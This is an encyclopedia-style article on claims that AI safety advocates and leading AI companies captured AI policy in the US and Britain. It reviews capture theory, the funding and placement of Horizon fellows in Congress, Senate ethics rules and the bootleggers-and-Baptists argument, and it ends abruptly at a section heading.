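# The political influence of AI safety advocates in the United States and Britain, and the charge of capture

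## Who the advocates are and what "capture" means

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some worry mainly about misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and others about people losing control of the systems. Since 2023 these advocates have advised ministers in London, placed staff in the US Congress, helped to draft state bills and spent money on American elections. Journalists, rival campaigners, technology investors and, in 2026, the Trump administration have accused them of capturing AI policy, either for an ideology or for the leading AI companies. Scholars have argued over the word "capture" for half a century, and the organisations accused of it do quite different jobs.

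### The organisations

Most of the early money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it put its total giving since 2014, across all causes, at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its AI programme started in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the movement by Campos, who runs an AI risk group, and Schiff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 funding for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people) at $168 million. These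 figures are not lobbying totals, though critics sometimes use them that way.

Research and policy institutes supply the arguments. The oldest, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI and shifted its focus to the dangers in 2005. The Future of Life Institute, launched with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and the heads of the top AI companies signed it.

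Placement programmes pay for specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Horizon fellowships are the best known. Lobbying groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in Washington, ask legislators for particular laws. Encode, which grew out of a 2020 student campaign against algorithms in California bail decisions, works on state and federal bills. ControlAI, from London, asks legislators to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Election groups are the newest. The Public First network, with money from the AI company Anthropic, backs candidates of both parties who favour binding rules. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) distinguishes this network from "AI populists" such as the Guardrails Alliance, who object less to the technology than to the people who control it, but one widely used spending tracker labels both "pro-safety". The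 populists are not safety advocates in the sense used here, so including their money overstates the safety side's total.

Many of the early funders and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria and farm animals. AI became more prominent through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were male, and the average age was 32. The fraud conviction of EA's best-known donor, the cryptocurrency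 founder Sam Bankman-Fried, damaged its reputation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Many advocates do not belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited people in the field, became worried about AI after decades of researching it. Anthropic is harder to classify. Scribner notes deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, but neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist.

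The advocates also disagree among themselves. Campos and Schiff describe an older circle around MIRI, which expected AI to improve in a sudden leap and thought making it safe would be extremely hard, and a later one around Dario Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, which expected gradual progress and chose to work closely with industry. The two sides still disagree about Anthropic and OpenAI, which one regards as more careful than their rivals and the other holds chiefly responsible for the race. They also still argue over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Critics inside the movement say the grant sped up the AI development they feared, while defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway and that the grant bought a say in its safety work. The advocates' policy demands range from transparency rules, under which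 companies publish their safety plans, through a temporary pause, to an outright ban on superintelligence. Anyone who charges that "the safety movement" captured a policy therefore needs to name the wing that wanted it, because a transparency law, for example, gives the people who want a ban almost nothing they asked for.

### From Stigler to evidence

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people, and firms want to use that power. They may seek cash, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because newcomers enter the industry and share it. American oil refiners therefore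 preferred import quotas, which by Stigler's figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but a country cannot hold a referendum on every such question, and following each one takes a voter more effort than it is worth.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The phrase became associated with his idea anyway, as did his method of inferring a rule's purpose from its effects, taking whoever gained from the rule to be the group it was meant to benefit.

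Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticize that method because almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will always find some. They are just as wary of treating a suggestive document as proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to come to favor the railroads.

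By Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, either in law or in application. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough for argument or evidence to refute. They must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest, and that the special interest acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Accusers often offer evidence of motive instead of action, which is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none.

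Capture comes in degrees. It is "weak" if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and "strong" if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. Capture can also remove regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. One of their examples of how this works is preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state law. The term "capture" could therefore apply equally to an AI company that lobbies a legislature into doing nothing and to one that lobbies for a licence its rivals cannot afford.

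The public interest remains hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests one workable measure, the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This helps when an agency bends an existing law, but much less when the dispute is over whether to pass a law at all, as it has been for most of AI policy.

### Influence without payment

Few bank regulators took bribes before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and many sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) argues that they so often believed what suited the banks because officials lean towards people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. In one experiment, the organisers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, in fact more or less at random,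 and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of the new consumer protection bureau to a large financial institution, where an executive mistook a bank regulator for one of the visitors and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Critics of AI safety advocates need the theory of cultural capture most, because so much of their case concerns shared social circles, universities and assumptions rather than bribery. It is also the hardest part of capture theory to prove. Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to show that cultural capture decided the outcome, since any belief has several possible causes and officials can usually cite respectable reasons for theirs. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as other kinds, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it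 harms the public and the beneficiaries deliberately set out to produce it.

### The four capture tests

Taken together, these works yield four questions to put to any alleged case.

1. **Action.** Did the group act to shape the decision? A motive, or an opinion it happened to share with the official, is not enough.
2. **Movement.** Did the decision move, compared with what officials already intended or would probably have done?
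3. **Benefit.** Whom did the change benefit?
4. **Departure.** Did it depart from a public interest stated independently, in a statute for instance, and not merely by the accuser or the accused?

American airline regulation shows how these tests apply. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and Stigler noted that by 1971 it had not let a single new trunk airline start. The benefit plainly went to the established carriers, which faced no new trunk rivals. There is also good evidence of departure. At a Senate hearing in 1975, an antitrust official from the Justice Department testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated, and in 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's control over entry. Movement is a little harder to show, but a law that allowed for new airlines had produced no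 new trunk lines in more than thirty years. The remaining test is action, which requires proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. Carpenter and Moss find such proof "elusive" even here, though they call this probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard.

If the evidence of action is weak even in the textbook case of capture, it is unreasonable to expect conclusive evidence in an AI case. But that weakness also shows that evidence of benefit alone does little to establish capture.

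### What insiders said about AI companies

The most direct attempt to apply capture theory to American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), concerns companies rather than cause groups. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others, including four with people at European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

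| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings, lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, posts and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
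| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

Money given to politicians ranks low in the table, though the interviews took place before AI companies and their investors began to spend heavily on elections. A well-funded nonprofit could also use nearly all of the channels at the top. One interviewee said that companies can back people whose sincere convictions already suit them, without having to change anyone's mind. Critics say much the same about Open Philanthropy's grants.

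Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was in a state of capture. The majority feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which suggests that the departure test will be hard to apply. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that would gain if people believed them.

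The study used a small, non-random sample and recorded what experts perceived, not what moved any particular decision. Its lead author, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, a research institute that has taken large grants from Open Philanthropy, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. The newer *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage of large international AI events instead of interviews. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Both studies catalogue methods more than they measure how often those methods succeed.

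### Why a cause group fits the definition badly

Nobody regulates MIRI or Encode as AI developers, and neither sells a product that a licensing rule would protect. Stigler's mechanism depends on concentrated gains and scattered losses. A rule against catastrophic AI would do roughly the reverse. Its costs would fall on a few rich companies that would scrutinize it closely, while its benefits, if the danger is real, would go to everyone.

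The theory does allow for capture by advocates. Stigler wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state for its own purposes. Carpenter and Moss say in a footnote that certain activists could capture a regulation because they value some good, such as safety or the environment, more than the general public does. Critics have accused environmental groups of capturing the Environmental Protection Agency in this way; Kwak mentions the charge and points readers to a rebuttal. Applied to AI, the complaint would be that advocates secure more safety than the public wants, given what it must give up in return. This complaint is coherent, but it needs evidence about what the public wants and how large the danger is, and the two sides disagree about the size of the danger.

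If capture were defined more widely, as any successful influence on government, the term would no longer be an accusation. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, has described capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. AI safety advocates certainly meet that description, and so do teachers' unions, hospitals and every trade association in Washington. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that universities, health care, lawyers and media companies would all have reasons to sway a central AI regulator.

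The benefit test still partly applies to a cause group. Its staff may gain jobs, grants and standing when governments take up its concerns, and the group may share a donor or a policy goal with a company that the rules would favour. Anthropic's funding of the Public First network is the clearest example. The classic definition applies again in that case, with the company as the suspected captor and the cause group as its instrument or ally.

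### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- **March and May 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety its statement on extinction.
- **June 2023:** The British government names the investor Ian Hogarth to chair its AI taskforce.
- **13 October 2023:** Politico reports that Open Philanthropy money pays for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
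- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, the most capable of their time.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
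- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order that directs federal agencies against state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, the state's own frontier AI law.
- **September 2026:** Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and officials attack effective altruism by name.
- **3 November 2026:** The midterm elections give AI money its first general-election test.

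## The charge that a donor-funded network took over AI policy

On 13 October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of AI advisers across official Washington. Those who make the charge would say that a single donor paid for advisers in Congress and the federal agencies, and for the think tanks that both consult, and so gained a hold over AI policy that no voter had granted. The accusation has lasted. In September 2026, Forlini reports, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

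### Who sat where in October 2023

Lazzaro's Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) summarized Bordelon's findings. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical specialists and helps them find temporary posts in government and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three chief lieutenants, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, a powerful Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, which had just unveiled plans for AI licensing. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee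 and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

A dozen advisers are not many in a city full of lobbyists, so the critics' case depends on where they worked and how few rivals they had. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that even in October 2026 no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI, and that Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. (Irwin writes for Transformer, whose publisher has itself taken Open Philanthropy money.) In most members' offices, an aide handles AI along with several other subjects, so a full-time specialist who costs the office nothing could easily become the person whose memo everyone else relies on.

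An aide who distrusted that memo and called a think tank might have reached one funded by the same donor. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security, and it paid for fellows at several others. Critics add that the influence outlasts the fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's recruitment notice, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, advertises that every alumnus so far has gone on to full-time policy or public service work or to graduate study. Horizon counts this as success, but critics take it to mean that a one-year grant can buy access for a whole career.

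Bordelon wrote that critics also feared the advisers' focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to afford it. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, retold the Politico story and featured her remark prominently.

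Lazzaro described the operation as covert. This is partly fair, because a constituent who wrote to a senator would not have known who paid the aide drafting the reply. But it is an unfair description of how Open Philanthropy handled the first cohort, since the foundation had published the fellows' names, backgrounds and hosts on its website.

### Following the money

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for that cohort. It supported 15 fellows and some of their host organisations, and it also covered the cost of running the programme, so the average of about $191,000 per fellow is not a salary. Ten of the fellows specialised in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the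 chipmaker Nvidia, joined Heinrich's office, where his duties included supporting the Senate AI Caucus. Julia Pan joined the staff of a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

The biographies that Open Philanthropy published describe fellows with a range of concerns about AI, not only catastrophe. Some had worked at institutes devoted to extreme risks, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Michael Yang, who had studied algorithmic fairness, went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology, and Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. Critics of Open Philanthropy say that it draws attention away from these subjects.

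When Politico asked about the connection, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly, and he denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, gave much the same account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot had no experience running a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy "incubated" the project and left its founder to run it.

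That account plausibly describes who made the daily decisions. It is less convincing for the first cohort, whose programme was called the "Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship" and was funded by the foundation. Later cohorts had a legally separate employer, though much of the money still came from the same couple. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry drawn from tax filings, puts grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024 at $30.1 million.

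| Recorded donor | Amount | Year | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $11,837,990 | 2023 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7,527,232 | 2024 | Not public |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6,451,344 | 2022 | Not public |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3,398,603 | 2024 | Not public |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $100,000 | 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
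| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | $75,000 | 2024 | Packard Foundation |
| Maurice Amado Foundation | $25,000 | 2023–2024 | Amado Foundation |

Good Ventures and the Action Fund together gave about 40% of the total, which is the minimum for the network's share. The three large donors whose money is "not public" manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that people use to give to charity. Tax filings name the institution that holds the account but not the person who gives through it. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists donor-advised funds among the usual channels for grants that the foundation recommends. The network's share could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the money, and tax filings alone are not enough to determine it.

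Horizon says that its donors span the ideological spectrum. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and the Amado money in the filings is less than 0.1 percent of the total. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon also says that it takes no government or corporate money. That statement addresses the charge that AI companies were paying the fellows, but not the complaint about one rich couple.

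### Who directs a fellow's work

A Horizon fellowship starts with roughly ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. Fellows and possible hosts then interview each other, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates. According to Zwetsloot, Horizon deliberately set these figures low to deter anyone who would not later work for a government wage. The host supervises the fellow and decides what they work on. Horizon's fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship.

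These points are a good answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy gave orders. Nobody has produced an instruction from the foundation to a fellow, and a senator can ignore an aide's advice or end the placement. They are weaker against the claim about selection, because a donor who supports people already worried about AI doesn't need to tell them what to think.

It is unclear whether Horizon selects for that worry. The institute says it does not screen for ideology, but its applicants are not a random sample of American engineers. Effective altruism's own opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy", next to biosecurity and information security. However, a source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. This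 evidence is anecdotal, and a survey of fellows' beliefs before and after the fellowship would be more informative.

The fellows have also worked for both parties. The Examiner counted nine whom Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices by 2025 and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. These placements are strong evidence against a partisan plot, though a critic could reply that a donor who wants influence whichever party wins would support placing fellows with both parties.

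### What the ethics rules require

Lazzaro and the Examiner both name the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that allows a nonprofit to pay people who work inside the federal government or Congress. The Senate's own ethics rules define a fellow as someone who works in the Senate while employed in the private sector or on a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021). The programme must exist primarily for the fellow's education, not to get the office's official work done, and the supervising senator judges whether it does. Offices must disclose who pays the fellow and how much in reports filed when the fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves.

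According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow paid primarily by "a single company, individual, or industry" also may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The House has a similar restriction, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog that has criticised externally funded fellowships for years.

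Tim Stretton, who directs its work on congressional oversight, applied the principle to Horizon. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws" and called this "a conflict of interest". The money came from a foundation, not an AI company, so his description of who paid is loose. The Senate rule leaves a gap here because it lists a company, an individual or an industry, but not a foundation, even though the committee's own definition of a fellow mentions foundations as sponsors. But Open Philanthropy says that two people account for most of its grantmaking. If Moskovitz or Tuna counts as the "individual", and a philanthropic cause counts as an "interest", a Senate fellow paid from the 2022 grant should not have worked on AI at all. If the rule covers only financial interests, the answer depends on the donors' investments.

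The critics have a stronger case under the clause about appearances. A donor with a well-known position on AI paid people to advise senators on AI, and many observers thought this looked like a conflict of interest. Horizon's public case is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of educational benefit. The institute told the Examiner that it helps policymakers get "deeply needed technical talent", which describes a staffing service more than a course of study. A senator could reasonably certify that a fellow learns a great deal on the job, but the stronger Horizon's argument that Congress lacks experts, the harder it is to claim that the fellowship's main purpose is to educate the fellow.

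Outside funding of congressional fellows is not unique to AI. For *The Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, the watchdog POGO reviewed hundreds of these placements and found that most fellows stayed a year and earned far less than permanent staff, but one stayed almost four years on $120,000 a year, close to the maximum Senate salary of the time. POGO complains that Congress writes reasonable rules and then does not enforce them.

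### Older fellowships

Horizon's defenders can point to a long tradition of outside organisations placing fellows in Congress. The American Political Science Association notes that it has been sending people to work on congressional staffs since 1953. In 2025–26 its fellows worked for nine House members and for senators including Adam Schiff and Jon Ossoff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a well-known science policy fellowship, which Joseph Keller had already been through when he became one of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows. TechCongress, a programme for technologists, placed its sixteenth cohort, of 15 people, in 2026. They will advise on AI and export controls, among other things, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Bordelon also scrutinised the wider practice in a Politico report of 3 December 2023 on key congressional staffers in the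 AI debate whose funding came from technology giants such as Google and Microsoft.

The precedents show that Horizon's method was ordinary and lawful, but not that its scale or concentration is ordinary. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and gives a figure of 35 more for the year, over twice the TechCongress class, though Horizon's total includes agencies and think tanks. APSA's fellows come from many disciplines and have no common cause, whereas Horizon's mostly work on AI and biotechnology, two of the donor's chosen fields. The comparison programmes are also not entirely independent of Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another database profile, lists $240,000 from Horizon to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. These sums are modest and could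 as easily reflect generosity towards rivals as an expanding network.

### From a desk in the office to the text of a bill

Bordelon's reports established placements, funding and, in many cases, shared views. Critics inferred that the network controlled legislation, but showing that would require other evidence, such as a draft with a fellow's changes in it, an email proposing a clause, or a colleague saying on the record that a senator's position had changed. Lazzaro's account of the October report includes no such evidence. Blumenthal's case is the most suggestive, because a former OpenAI employee worked in his office as a fellow while he sat on a committee that was proposing licences, a policy OpenAI's chief executive had publicly supported. Even there, nobody has shown that the fellow brought the idea or that Blumenthal would have held another view without a fellow, and Congress has still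 not passed a licensing law.

*Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, on the forum LessWrong, collects the stories in Politico's series. The later ones focused more on institutions. One examined RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI, and another covered a congressional warning to a federal science agency over an AI grant to a think tank with ties to the technology industry. Members of Congress were objecting to the network's grants within weeks of the first report, which would be odd if the network had members of Congress under its control.

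Two years later, the conservative Washington Examiner came closer to naming a bill. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) turned from licensing to export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. The best evidence came from Horizon's own profiles. One fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, had researched whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. This partly passes the action test, since it shows people from the programme working on a policy that the donor's movement wanted. It does not show who chose the policy, and Horizon would say that the host office did.

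The bill was the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. It would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips, and senators had included it in their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow and, during the fellowship, had drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no reply.

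The office's silence is the closest either investigation came to tracing a named bill to a fellow, and it is weak evidence, because an office may ignore a reporter for many reasons. The movement test is hardest to pass here because the idea had an obvious alternative source. National security hawks wanted to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons, as the Examiner itself explains, so a Republican senator could have arrived at the bill without help from effective altruists. A fellow might still have supplied the technical detail that made the bill workable, which would be real influence, though of a kind every competent aide has.

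The Examiner followed up with *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which extended the charge to the press. It reported that The Argument, a centre-left outlet, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and had since published articles critical of AI companies. The grant's stated purpose was journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. Again, the grant and the articles are matters of record, but the suggestion that the money influenced the coverage is a guess.

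Events in Congress after 2023 are also difficult to reconcile with a takeover. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, published by Politico in 2024, described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. A year earlier, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and wanted regulation. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and said that being scared of frontier models was no longer enough. He wanted to know what harm a law was supposed to prevent before legislating.

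## The charge that safety rules serve the leading AI companies

Deborah Raji objected to licensing because only a few companies could afford it, an objection that applies no matter who paid the people advising on the rule. Senators could write a licensing law without any outside help and still leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with fewer competitors. Those companies might then have a selfish reason to support rules that appear to restrain them, and AI safety advocates might be lobbying for the companies' interests without being paid by them.

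### Fixed costs

A developer that needs a licence or has to test its models before release must pay for lawyers, evaluators and security staff. Much of that cost is fixed, so it stays about the same however much the company sells. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of a rule that costs every developer $5 million a year.

| Invented company | Annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Share of revenue |
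|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |
| Challenger | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| Start-up | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |

The giant would hardly notice the rule, while the start-up would probably close or sell itself to a larger company. But the giant also loses $5 million. If it earns 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it must take $20 million of sales from rivals to break even, and this start-up has only $10 million. The giant would profit if the rule kept out many small rivals, or one that would have become a giant itself. The second possibility is plausible, since Anthropic, now a leading AI company, was founded only in 2021.

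Safety rules could protect the leading AI companies from open-source models as well as from start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, imagines makers of new drugs designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. It accuses Dario Amodei of something similar for proposing that the federal government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, a power it treats as a restriction on open-source AI. Models that anyone may download and run are the closest thing AI has to generic drugs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) notes that the smaller ones run on a laptop or even a phone, and doubts that the leading labs' spending on data centres makes sense given this competition. A rule that kept these models off the market could be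 worth far more to Anthropic than the failure of a few start-ups. But safety advocates have their own reason to want tests before release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. In parts of the United States, the law banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The two groups did not have to meet, or even approve of each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could reward them with money.

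The Baptists in this story can be sincere, and the ban can be a good one. The story helps in practice by directing attention to a rule's details, because the two groups usually agree on having a rule but differ over what it should contain. In 1977, for example, the US Congress in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Environmentalists got a rule that looked strict, and eastern mines kept customers for their dirtier coal.

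Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition. He added that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. That goes too far, since it would count every professional campaigner as a profiteer, including those whose employers have no product to protect. Andreessen also had an interest in the outcome, as an investor and a director of Meta, which was giving its models away.

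### Ties between the funders and the companies

Some funders of AI safety work have had close personal ties to people at the leading AI companies. When Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it publicly disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who ran it. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant arrangement and stayed until 2021, by which time the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025.

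The financial ties are just as close. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and helped found the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz invested in it. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, biosecurity and AI researchers complained of the "close personal and financial ties" between effective altruism's billionaire backers and the two companies, and one called the movement's growth in Washington "an epic infiltration". According to press reports in 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. That removes much of his personal profit but leaves a financial interest, because the nonprofit has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

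These ties are good reason to discount Open Philanthropy's opinion of Anthropic. It is harder to show that they led to a particular rule, because a marriage or a shareholding is evidence only of motive. Open Philanthropy's grantees have also criticized Anthropic. The harshest published criticism of the company's proposed federal law appeared in Transformer, whose publisher has received money from the foundation.

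### Sacks against Clark

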